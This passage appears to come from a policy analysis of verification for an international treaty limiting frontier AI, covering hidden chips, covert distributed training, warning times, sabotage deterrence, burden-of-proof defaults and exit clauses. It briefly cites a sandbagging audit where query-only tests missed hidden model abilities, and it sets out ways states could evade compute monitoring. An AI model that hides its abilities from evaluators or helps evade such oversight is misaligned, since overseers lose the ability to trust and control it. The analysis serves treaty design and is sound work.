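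He also expected suspected states to refuse very intrusive inspections if they thought they would be attacked whatever the results. In April 2003 North Korea's foreign ministry declared that the Iraq war taught the need for "a powerful physical deterrent". But as Friend says, North Korea had been escalating before the war, and the war may only have given it a convenient justification. Libya instead renounced its weapons programmes in December 2003, and some American officials credited the invasion. Rebels with NATO air support overthrew Libya's government in 2011, and North Korea has cited that too.

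### Which costs carry over to AI?

Invasion is the least likely consequence when the accused state is a nuclear power. Sabotage and cyberattacks on data centres are easier to imagine, and a smaller state without nuclear weapons might face air strikes.

Under an AI treaty, sanctions would mean withheld chips or a forced shutdown. A wrongly sanctioned state could get its chips running again, but it would still have lost development time. If the length of task that leading systems can handle doubles every four months, a state held back for a year would end up about eightfold behind on that measure. It could close some of the gap by copying what others had done in the meantime.

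Lasting suspicion would probably be worse under an AI treaty than it was in Iraq. A government might discover that one of its laboratories had accidentally crossed the capability ceiling, and quietly delete the model. That would repeat Iraq's mistake of 1991 by destroying the best evidence of what the model was. Calling in inspectors to watch the deletion would help, but they could not know whether another copy existed. South Africa's uranium could not be in its drums and somewhere else at the same time, but a file can be in two places at once.

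Computing power is the one thing in AI that inspectors could account for as they do uranium, and any discrepancy would cause the same arguments. If an honest operator declared 10^25 operations but its usual bookkeeping left out a third of the true total, 5 × 10^24 operations would be unaccounted for. That is five times the level above which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a training run, so a suspicious rival would see room for several secret models.

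A treaty could limit this by settling, before any dispute, what evidence closes a gap of a given size and when a gap becomes too old to matter. Twelve years after the ceasefire, UNMOVIC was still trying to write down what evidence would close each gap. UNSCOM learned in 1991 that Iraqi chemists could not keep nerve agent stable for long, and Mathews asks why the United States was still treating that agent as a threat in 2003. Missing operations from three years ago likewise matter much less once anyone can download a model as capable as any those operations could have produced.

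Testimony from Iraqis eventually settled whether Iraq had weapons. Nobody ever reconciled the bomb ledgers or accounted for the litres of anthrax, but Blix changed his mind because so many Iraqis who should have known of weapons did not. A large AI project also has hundreds of staff who remember it after the files are gone. But Iraqi scientists could speak freely only because their government had fallen, and some stayed afraid even then. Interviews under a treaty would take place with the government still in power, and a team of five that fine-tunes a stolen model leaves few witnesses.

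If nobody can settle an accusation about a deleted model, the accuser can't be proven wrong. American credibility suffered after 2003 because the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq publicly failed. A government that accuses its rival of hiding an AI system doesn't run that risk, so it may accuse more freely. Governments and companies may also invite accusations by boasting about their AI to impress investors, voters and enemies. Under a presumption of capability, a boast could be enough to shift the burden of proof to the accused.

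The excuse to race carries over most easily to AI, since it requires neither an invasion nor a finding of guilt. In the late 1950s, American politicians and some intelligence officers believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by bragging that his factories turned out rockets like sausages. In September 1961, American analysts used satellite photographs to cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. President Kennedy had sped up the American missile programmes that spring, and he did not slow them down after the estimate fell.

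## What does a missed breakout cost, and how much warning would there be?

American analysts could correct their overestimate of Soviet missiles in 1961 because launch sites are visible from space. Governments have also missed real weapons programmes, and those errors took much longer to come to light. Iraq built a secret nuclear programme while inspectors visited regularly, and the Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme under a treaty that banned it. These cases show how long a violation can last and what eventually exposes it. They bear on M, the harm of a missed violation, and on warning time, the time between detecting a violation and the point when it is too late to respond.

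### Iraq before 1991

Iraq ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear fuel at its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Israel suspected that a reactor under construction there would be used to make a bomb, and its aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981. Iraq then began enriching uranium in secret. One method used huge electromagnets. The United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way, but later abandoned the method because it used so much electricity. By some accounts, the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000 during the 1980s.

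Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not visit because Iraq had declared no nuclear material there. The inspectors correctly reported that all the declared material was in place. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a rushed effort to extract highly enriched uranium from the declared fuel, enough for perhaps one bomb. Inspectors came only about every six months, so Iraq could have removed the fuel after one visit and hoped to finish before the next. The coalition's bombing stopped the work in January 1991.

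When the bombing of Iraq began in 1991, the coalition's target list included two nuclear sites. UN inspectors later found more than twenty. A defector described the magnets Iraq used to enrich uranium in the summer of 1991, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away from a military base while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The enrichment programme had by then run for about nine years. Estimates of how long Iraq still needed to build a bomb vary from months to several years.

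### A treaty with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs as weapons. It took effect in 1975 without any inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians, and it had recently founded Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug company while doing research for the military. At its height the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

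In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly accused it of a treaty violation the following year, but some American scientists found the meat story plausible, and the dispute went on for more than a decade. In 1992 a team of outside scientists was able to investigate and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

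Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. He described a programme much larger than Western governments had suspected. British and American officials confronted the Soviet leadership in private and visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied everything. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. American officials have doubted ever since that Russia closed all of it.

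Neither violation ended in catastrophe, but this was partly luck, so the two cases are weak evidence about M. Iraq chose to invade Kuwait before it had a bomb. Had it waited a few years, the coalition might have faced a nuclear-armed opponent. No war arose in which the Soviet Union would have used its weapons, and the worst known harm fell on its own citizens. The cases are better evidence about detection, which took 9 years and depended on a lost war in Iraq's case, and took 14 years and depended on a defector in the Soviet case.

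### Why a missed AI violation could cost more

Iraq's magnets weighed many tonnes, and inspectors could destroy them. Each further bomb would also have needed another stock of enriched uranium. But once a state has copied a trained AI model, destroying the data centre that produced it removes only one copy. Other states may still be able to stop a training project if inspectors discover it before training ends, but after that it is too late to prevent the breakout.

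Keeping a model secret also gives rivals a reason to steal it. Lohn (2026) testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that nobody in China could try out Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. A government that suspected its rival of hiding a model banned by the treaty would have the same reason to steal it, and if the theft succeeded, two states would have the banned model.

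A late response can still limit the damage by restricting the violator's computing, because copies of the model are useless without chips to run them on. That works only while the violator's large data centres remain under outside control. A state that has decided to break out openly could load the model onto its declared chips the same day. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, makes a related criticism of treaties that limit what legal data centres may do but let them keep growing. He compares their unused potential to dry tinder, because states could turn the chips to forbidden research as soon as the treaty failed.

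The advantage may also compound. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, a state that cheats for a year while the others stand still ends up eightfold ahead. If the others then find out and restart their own programmes, and everyone improves at the same pace, the gap stays at eightfold. If the violator's model speeds up its own research, so that its ability doubles every two months while the others' still doubles every four, the gap reaches 64-fold a year later. If the others can copy what the violator did and double every two months while the violator doubles every four, they catch up by the end of that year.

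There are good reasons to expect the last of these outcomes. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it could not turn that monopoly into lasting control over the Soviet Union. In 2025 an American AI executive rejected the idea that the United States led China by 18 months and put the lead closer to three. A hidden AI system would also have to act in the world to win a conflict, and if its owner first had to build factories, robots and drones, rivals would see the construction and have time to respond.

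Cyberattacks are the main exception, because they need no factories. Lohn says leading models are beginning to give a tactical advantage in cybersecurity, and the companies building them hold thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities. Whether a lead compounds depends largely on how much AI can speed up its own improvement without more chips, which nobody has publicly established. In a paper on international security, OpenAI sees substantial uncertainty about AI's geopolitical effects and regards the early Cold War, with its close calls and good deal of luck, as the closest parallel. A government can therefore defend a low M or a very high one.

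### How many chips could a state hide?

The most detailed public estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of American forecasters. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree around 2030 to move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect, and so delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. A supplement on covert projects estimates how many chips a state could divert, how much progress those chips would allow, and how likely others would be to notice.

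The supplement estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does so competently, and that the United States carries out its own side of the plan well. Washington might well have ambiguous evidence of a project that size, so the number of chips a state can hide depends partly on the standard of proof its rival requires before acting.

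The scenario measures computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the output of a single Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. It assumes a world total of about 200 million by the start of 2029, so the estimated range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. In the scenario's branch about a covert Chinese project, the figure is about 500,000, or 0.25 per cent of the total. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, puts the share that would escape tracking at 1.5 per cent, or 3 million, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

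Chip smuggling offers some evidence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them, and the rest are inferred to have escaped investigators' notice.

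This shows that as many chips as the scenario's hidden project uses can cross a border against the wishes of the country that designed them, but not that they could stay hidden under a treaty. The smugglers hid the chips from American customs officials, and many may now be in ordinary Chinese data centres, where inspectors with access would find them. Inspectors would have to search a whole country for the rest, and Epoch AI's wide range shows how uncertain the starting inventory would be.

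### How fast could a hidden project move?

In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2031 if the two powers race, but if they make an agreement in 2030, the covert project doesn't reach it until about 2044. Readers found it strange that a year's remaining work would take more than a decade, especially because the plan also makes nearly all AI research public, so the covert team can read everyone else's discoveries.

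The AI Futures Project argues that computing limits the covert project's pace. In a race, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, and the covert project has 500,000, or 0.5 per cent of that half. If progress were strictly proportional to computing, it would need 200 years to do one year of the race's work. The estimate of a little over a decade therefore already favours the violator, since it allows for published ideas and for gains that do not depend on scale. The plan also steers permitted progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to hidden projects.

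Critics doubt that the hidden project would be so slow. By one common estimate, the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as one H100. If so, 500,000 chips have the raw capacity of half a million brains, and a more efficient learning method might use that capacity far better than present methods do. If such a method were published, the legal projects' advantage would matter much less. But AI chips wear out. If most failed after about five years and the hidden project could not replace them, it would shrink long before a decade had passed.

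In its scenario, the AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project would both stay undetected and move fast enough to win at less than 10 per cent, and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. One reader objected that China might cheat anyway, since it would benefit from an agreement that slowed the United States even if its covert project failed.

The odds also leave out what happens if the agreement fails for other reasons. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario's own forecast gives about a 48 per cent chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. A hidden project would then only have to be somewhat ahead when everyone else starts racing again, rather than reach superintelligence unaided, so the gain from cheating is larger than the 10 per cent figure suggests.

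The value of hidden chips depends on how many chips everyone else is allowed to have. When legal projects run 200 million chips, a secret 100,000 give little advantage. If a stricter treaty dismantled the chip factories and most existing chips, the same 100,000 could put their owner in the lead, so a ban would require a more thorough search than a managed slowdown. But a secretly built AI would arguably have little to seize or direct in a world with few data centres and robots, and building the means to use its abilities would take longer and attract more notice.

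### Small sites and small experiments

A violator could also avoid needing a large hidden site. The original version of MIRI's agreement left groups of up to 16 leading chips unregistered, so a violator could have kept thousands of groups just below that limit and trained one model across all of them over the internet. The agreement already banned such training, but an inspector who found one group would have seen only a small, apparently legal set of computers.

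MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of this method and proposes also limiting the total memory attached to an unregistered group of chips to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s. This nearly doubles the violator's costs and requires five times as many sites, because each can hold fewer chips. MIRI expects that the violator would need technicians to visit tens of thousands of sites, and that at least one person would reveal the operation.

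More sites should make a secret harder to keep. If each site has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the project in a given year, a project with 4,000 sites has a 67 per cent chance of going undetected that year, and one with 20,000 sites has about a 14 per cent chance.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and the Soviet case suggests that it could be too high for a closed state. Tens of thousands of people worked on the biological programme for 14 years before Pasechnik defected. The state controlled the borders, and many of the workers did not know the programme's purpose. A technician who maintains sealed boxes in a warehouse may not know what they do either.

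MIRI's simulation also extrapolates published experimental results to untested scales. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The same article reports an AI Futures Project estimate that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. No state could secretly enlist that many devices.

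Research is much easier to hide than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, leading 2024 models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. About half of the methods needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or about 10^21 operations in total. Eight chips running at 30 per cent of full speed would perform that many in about five days. MIRI's agreement allows anyone to keep twice that many chips unregistered, and requires approval for a training run only at ten times that many operations. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster.

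Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important ideas bring their full benefit only at scale. A covert team would therefore need more chips to find out which of its ideas worked, which would make it easier to detect. Scher also estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance the leading models. He guesses that a criminal ban would reduce the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative.

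Automation could undo much of this. Once AI systems do most AI research, a violator will need fewer human experts, leaving fewer people to interview or persuade to talk. Copies of an AI system that does research are easy to make and hard to find, particularly if they run on ordinary hardware. One of the 28 verification mechanisms that Scher lists avoids this problem by having inspectors test declared models for improvements that their declared training cannot explain. That might expose a state that used its secret methods in declared models, but not one that saved them for a hidden model.

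### Twelve months from start to finish

We can estimate the warning time for a hypothetical state that has hidden 500,000 H100-equivalents. Each performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed and averages 30 per cent of that, so together they perform about 4 × 10^26 operations a month. The state spends nine months installing the chips and running experiments, then three months training a forbidden model with 1.2 × 10^27 operations.

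Once training ends, at month 12, the state can copy the weights, and a response comes too late. If foreign intelligence detects the project at month 7, the warning time is five months. Other states need one month to confirm the evidence, one to agree on what to do and two to force a shutdown, which leaves one month to spare. The table varies these assumptions one or two at a time.

| Case | Training ends (month) | Detection (month) | Warning time | Time to respond | What remains |
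|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 12 | 7 | 5 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| States argue for three more months | 12 | 7 | 5 months | 7 months | 2 months too late |
| Detection during training | 12 | 10 | 2 months | 4 months | 2 months too late |
| Better algorithms cut training computation to a ninth | 9.3 | 7 | 2.3 months | 4 months | 1.7 months too late |
| The state improves an existing model and needs only 3 months | 3 | 7 | None | 4 months | 8 months too late |
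| The project needs ten years, and detection takes five | 120 | 60 | 60 months | 4 months | 56 months |
| The project needs ten years, and detection takes 14 | 120 | 168 | None | 4 months | 52 months too late |

In the fourth row, the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year for two years, the rate assumed in the earlier discussion of thresholds. The last two rows use the AI Futures Project's rough estimate of how long a hidden project would take. Even slow inspectors would uncover a project that long, unless they were as slow as the world was to uncover the Soviet biological programme. The length of the project therefore matters more than anything inspectors could do, and experts disagree about it more than about any other quantity.

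Detection also depends on chance. In the basic case, it has to happen by month 8 to leave four months for the response. If inspectors and spies have a 10 per cent chance of finding the project each month, they have a 57 per cent chance of finding it by then. With a monthly chance of 5 per cent, that falls to 34 per cent, and with 20 per cent it rises to 83 per cent.

These detection rates go into the compliance condition. With the penalty of 4 and false-alarm rate of 5 per cent used before, a 57 per cent chance of detection deters states that would gain less than about 4.8 from cheating. With better algorithms, inspectors have to detect the violation by month 5.3. They have a 43 per cent chance of doing so, which deters only states that would gain less than about 2.7. The treaty deters fewer states because the violation is quicker, even though the inspectors are no worse.

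### What states might do on suspicion alone

A government that expects one month to spare will be tempted to act before it has proof. It could restart its own forbidden work, send spies after the suspected model, or try to disable the suspected project.

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage already deters the major powers from aggressive bids to dominate AI. In their account, each state expects its rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. The three call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. To keep it stable, they recommend that states build large data centres far from cities and tell each other in advance how they would escalate.

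Sabotage could add warning time by delaying the violator's training, and the means seem to exist. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report, which its authors circulated in the White House, that found that relatively cheap attacks could disable the leading AI data centres for months. In the second row of the table, a three-month delay would turn a warning that comes two months too late into one that comes with a month to spare.

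But a state that attacks on the first alarm will often attack an innocent one. In the earlier example, 475 of the 775 flagged states had complied, so if the verifier sabotaged all of them, 61 per cent of its attacks would hit innocent states. A second inspection would clear some of these states, but a nervous government will skip it if it takes two months and only one month of warning remains. Short warning therefore makes a false alarm more likely to lead to an attack.

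Sabotage also raises F, the harm of a false accusation. The earlier threshold of 4.8 per cent, for a missed violation 20 times as bad as a false accusation, may be reasonable if acting means a diplomatic quarrel or another inspection. If acting means an attack that does ten times as much harm to an innocent state, the threshold rises to 33 per cent, and the 39 per cent probability of a violation after an alarm is still high enough to justify it. If the innocent state retaliates and the harm is 20 times that of a quarrel or inspection, the threshold is 50 per cent and the alarm no longer justifies an attack. A government that ignores the chance of retaliation will therefore attack on too little evidence.

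The threat of sabotage also works better against declared data centres than hidden ones, because an attacker needs to know where the chips are. The AI Futures Project's plan makes use of this vulnerability by placing each power's data centres where the other could destroy them if the agreement broke down. Chinese data centres might be in Canada, for instance, and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman replies that vulnerable and valuable sites invite seizure, sabotage or a rushed attack during a false alarm. Nuclear missiles on submarines can survive a first strike, so their owner can wait for better information, whereas the owner of an exposed data centre risks losing it by waiting.

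States have attacked suspected nuclear weapons programs with mixed results. Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. In 1981 Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor at Tuwaitha that was under IAEA safeguards, and Iraq responded by pursuing a bomb at sites that inspectors did not visit.

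## Who decides when the evidence is inconclusive, and what happens next?

Israel alone judged the evidence about Iraq's reactor, then acted on its conclusion. A treaty can give suspicious governments an alternative if it names a judge in advance and says what the accused state must do while the judge deliberates. How the judge should treat the evidence depends on the treaty's default, as a hypothetical case shows.

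### One case under three defaults

States A and B have signed a treaty that forbids AI models able to break into well-defended networks without human help. B declares its most capable model, and a verifier gives the model a test that both sides agreed on. The verifier has only query access, so its staff can send the model prompts and read the answers but can't look inside it or train it further. The model fails every task, as B said it would. Two months later, satellite images show a building that B never declared, with new power lines and cooling equipment and room for about 10,000 AI chips.

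Suppose the verifier started with a 5 per cent suspicion that B was in violation. In the UK sandbagging audit, methods that used only a model's answers did very little to expose hidden abilities, so a 20 per cent detection rate is reasonable for this test. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the clean result lowers suspicion only to about 4.2 per cent. If such images turn up ten times as often for violators as for compliant states, which sometimes forget to list an ordinary server hall, suspicion then rises to about 31 per cent. A will want to act on any suspicion above 4.8 per cent if it thinks a missed violation is 20 times as bad as a false accusation, while B will oppose action below 50 per cent if it thinks the two mistakes are equally bad.

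If the treaty presumes the capability, B already bears the burden of proof because of the computing power behind its declared model, and a test with only query access is too weak to meet that burden. B has to let the verifier train the model further and has to account for the building. In the meantime, it can't use the model. If B also had to switch off 100,000 declared chips for 90 days, that would cost it about $150 million at the prices used earlier.

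If the treaty accepts declared limits, the test result matches B's declaration, so the verifier has no grounds to ask for more access to the model. The building does contradict the declaration, so the verifier can demand a visit, but B carries on as normal until then. If the building is what A fears, 10,000 chips at 30 per cent of full speed could perform about 2.3 × 10^25 operations in those 90 days, 23 times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban a training run.

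If the treaty accepts a margin of uncertainty, the test score is too far below the ceiling to trigger talks. The building does trigger them, but no margin can cover it for long. Within an hour, its chips would pass the amount of computation that requires approval under MIRI's draft, and within four days they would pass the amount it bans.

| | Presume the capability | Accept declared limits | Accept a margin |
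|---|---|---|---|
| What B must do | Open the model to further training, account for the building, and leave the model unused until then | Explain the building and admit inspectors | Explain the building in talks and offer data or access |
| What the verifier must do | Judge whether B's evidence is good enough | Show that the images contradict the declaration, then inspect | Show that a reading lies beyond the band before accusing B |
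| Who bears the cost while doubt lasts | B, which loses the use of its model and perhaps its chips | A and other states, which may face a hidden project | Mostly A, though B has to disclose something in the talks |
| Likelier error | False accusation | Missed violation, especially in the declared model | Missed violation, if B hides an ability or stays inside the band |

Suppose inspectors then visit the building, with a 90 per cent chance of recognising an AI data centre if it is one. If they find ordinary servers, suspicion falls from 31 per cent back to 4.2 per cent. The visit cancels the effect of the images, but the verifier learns nothing new about the declared model. That would require deeper access to the model, and of the three defaults, only the presumption of capability gives B a reason to grant that access.

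### Who should judge?

Someone has to make a decision based on the 31 per cent figure. The simplest arrangement is for A and B to judge each other, as the superpowers did under the Cold War missile treaties using their own satellites. A rival can judge quickly and doesn't have to share its intelligence with anyone. But it is also the accuser and a competitor, so other governments have little reason to accept its verdict.

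The 1972 treaty on missile defence sent disputes to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met in private. The commission could clear up misunderstandings, but neither side could outvote the other. American intelligence spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, and Moscow did not admit until 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided that kind of deadlock. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access to a suspicious site within 14 days, a commission of eight members had 7 days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had 3 more days to comply. Five votes were enough, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a decision that the Western members supported. This made the arrangement attractive to Western governments, but for the same reason a great power would be unlikely to accept it for itself.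 The 24 days would also be too long for AI, because in that time the building in State B could perform six times the operations needed to cross the threshold of MIRI's ban.

A technical secretariat has the expertise to assess what is in the building and how weak the query test was, but no special authority to decide how much worse a missed violation is than a false accusation. That judgement sets the threshold for finding a violation. The OPCW has separated the two tasks. In 2018 its member states authorised its staff to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In 2020 the investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, and in 2021 the member states voted to suspend Syria's voting rights.

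Secretariats also face political pressure. In 2002 the OPCW's members dismissed its first director-general, José Bustani, after a campaign led by the United States, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. An AI secretariat with staff from both rivals would face similar campaigns whenever it reported something inconvenient.

A political board can weigh the consequences of a decision because its members are accountable for them, but the outcome then depends heavily on its voting rule. If a board were evenly divided on the same evidence, State B would be inspected under the chemical convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it, but not under the nuclear test ban, where enough members must vote to approve one.

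In a treaty with two dominant members, it is hard to find anyone to cast the deciding vote. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let a few smaller states decide who enters its data centres. The parties can rely less on such a vote by specifying in the treaty what happens automatically after each kind of evidence, and voting only on the most serious consequences.

### Consequences in steps

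If a treaty recognises only compliance and breach, its judge must either ignore weak evidence or treat it as proof. A treaty with graduated responses lets the same evidence justify a small measure but not a large one. Suppose a missed violation does 100 units of harm, a needless inspection visit 1, a needless shutdown of one building 10, and needless trade sanctions 100. If each measure would stop a violation equally well, a visit is justified when the probability of a violation is above about 1 per cent, a shutdown above about 9 per cent and sanctions above 50 per cent. At 31 per cent, B should admit inspectors and cut the power to the building, and nobody should impose sanctions yet. A visit doesn't stop a violation by itself, so its real threshold is higher, but a needless visit does so little harm that this hardly matters.

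Daley proposes a fast process for challenges and suggests closer inspection or a suspension of mutual market access as possible consequences. For B, the steps might look like this:

- Within two days of receiving the images, B explains the building and switches off any AI chips inside it.
- Within a week, inspectors visit, or B offers another check that the secretariat considers good enough.
- If B does neither, the burden of proof moves to B, and the secretariat stops approving its new training runs.
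- If the doubt remains after a month, trade measures begin unless the board votes to hold them back.

Switching off 10,000 chips costs about $170,000 a day, or about $4 million even if the dispute takes 24 days. No forbidden training could happen in the building during that time. The shutdown can't undo anything that happened before the images were taken, so inspectors would still want the building's logs.

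Each step needs a deadline and a default outcome, or a violator can use up the time allowed at every stage. The Iran agreement took this to an extreme. If a party complained to the UN Security Council of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto, which usually protects an accused state, would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A default outcome can take effect despite a veto, but it can't make the states that disagree enforce it.

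An inquiry into a suspected violation also needs an end date. In December 2015 the IAEA's board closed its long inquiry into whether Iran had worked on a bomb. The agency had concluded that Iran ran a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and had found no credible signs of such work after 2009, although Iran's answers left gaps. Closing the inquiry allowed the nuclear agreement to go ahead. In April 2018 Israel revealed an archive that its agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran, and the IAEA later began asking about undeclared sites in Iran.

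A closed case should reopen only for new evidence of a different kind. If inspectors have found ordinary servers in B's building, another satellite image of the same roof shouldn't restart the process, but a report from an engineer who worked there should.

The nuclear test ban treaty has stronger penalties than the chemical convention for frivolous or abusive inspection requests. Its council can make the accuser pay, and can also suspend the accuser's right to request inspections or sit on the council. These penalties discourage malicious requests but don't compensate the accused. An AI treaty could also pay an innocent state for its losses, which would reduce the harm of a false accusation and so allow inspectors to act on weaker evidence.

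A fund could easily cover $4 million for idle chips, but it couldn't return a secret that an inspector had learned or the development time lost in a long shutdown. It should pay only for documented losses, because otherwise a state could put up a suspicious building to collect compensation. If the treaty required B to declare the building and B didn't, B caused the doubt and has a weak claim. An accuser that was honestly mistaken should pay nothing, since no state has ever requested a challenge inspection for chemical weapons and fining mistakes wouldn't encourage states to start.

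### Defaults that change with the facts

A treaty need not use one default throughout, and could be stricter about the capabilities that would do the most damage. If a missed violation were only twice as bad as a false accusation, the threshold would be 33 per cent, and B would remain in good standing even with 31 per cent suspicion. If a missed violation were 50 times as bad, the threshold would be 2 per cent, and B would carry the burden of proof even before anyone noticed the building. A treaty might therefore accept a party's declarations about common hacking tools, but presume that it has models that could help to design a pandemic virus unless it shows otherwise.

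Separate defaults for each capability are hard to apply to general-purpose models. The same model writes code, answers questions about biology and does research, so a state that must prove its model can't help create a virus has to open the whole model to inspection. The strictest default then applies to everything the model does. Separate defaults would work better if they depended on something that differs between models, such as the amount of computation used to develop them.

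States can also earn trust by giving access. The IAEA already makes fewer inspections in states that have given it enough access to reach its "broader conclusion". In the invented case, suppose B allows further training of its model as a test, and that this kind of test catches 90 per cent of violators. A clean result would lower the original 5 per cent suspicion to about 0.6 per cent, which is low enough even for a verifier with a 2 per cent threshold. The treaty could then suspend the presumption for a year, or until someone published a major new technique.

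The credit for granting access should apply only to the claim inspectors tested with it. If B gives inspectors full access to its model, they still learn nothing about the building. Otherwise, a state with a hidden project could use a thorough inspection of its harmless model to earn general goodwill.

If B refuses a visit and every reasonable substitute, the burden of proof should shift to B for the building in question. Everyone can see that B has failed to do something it promised, so no one has to conclude that the building holds a forbidden project. The great powers may resist even this rule, since the United States and China both run classified computing and would each expect to refuse some requests.

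The original treaty has to include the rules for these shifts in the burden of proof. Deterrence depends on that commitment, and a suspected state will see any shift the rules did not provide for as a new demand, as Iraq did.

### Leaving the treaty

A state that dislikes the default, or the way a judge applies it, can leave the treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at arms control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that sets out conditions under which the whole agreement ends. Their exit terms mainly cover a single state that wants to leave before the agreement's goal has been reached.

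Exit clauses usually let the departing state decide for itself whether withdrawal is justified. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. General treaty law is stricter, allowing a party to suspend a treaty for another party's material breach only if that breach has occurred. With 31 per cent suspicion, A could not show a breach by B, but it could call the building an extraordinary event and withdraw. An exit clause therefore limits how far the default can favour either side, because one of them will withdraw if the default is too lenient for A or too strict for B.

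Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed on a limit on training computation, and recommends a notice period of four months. He is concerned that a state outside the agreement could buy enough chips to reach the limit and start building a data centre, and he wants members to be free to resume work before that state catches up. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave members bound while the outsider overtook them. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study he cites.

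The risk that a member will break out favours a longer notice period. In the earlier example of a hidden project, other states had five months' warning and needed four to respond. If a member instead announced its withdrawal, kept to the limits under inspection for four months, and then spent three months training a forbidden model, the others would have seven months' warning. The treaty is safer if a state that wants to leave does so openly. That advantage shrinks if the state can install chips and finish its experiments during the notice period, so the inspections and limits both have to last until the final day.

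North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and suspended the announcement one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003 it declared that only that one day of notice remained. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. An AI treaty could close this gap by restarting the notice period after any suspension. It could also require states that leave to answer questions about their conduct as members.

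Finke also considers how the limits should end for everyone. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers who expect no renewal would use the final months to prepare. That would raise new suspicions, because a data centre intended for lawful use after expiry looks the same from above as one intended for a breakout. He prefers a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

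The organisation would face the burden of proof again, on a larger scale. Someone would have to show that future AI systems were safe enough, or the limits would stay. Finke expects members to disagree with an expert council about which risks matter and how cautious to be, and to see the council's power as a loss of sovereignty.

### How doubt feeds on itself

Better instruments may not make these disputes easier to settle. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification to argue that "adequate" verification is a political settlement. Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, since instruments have detection limits and evasion has drawbacks. Within that range, politicians decide how much risk to accept, and some of them use real uncertainty to defeat agreements they already oppose.

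Daley's example is the underground cavity that could muffle a nuclear test. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions about rock and construction that made cheating easiest, and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the digging. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard followed from the science alone. Daley expects a limit on AI training to attract objections that are really "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

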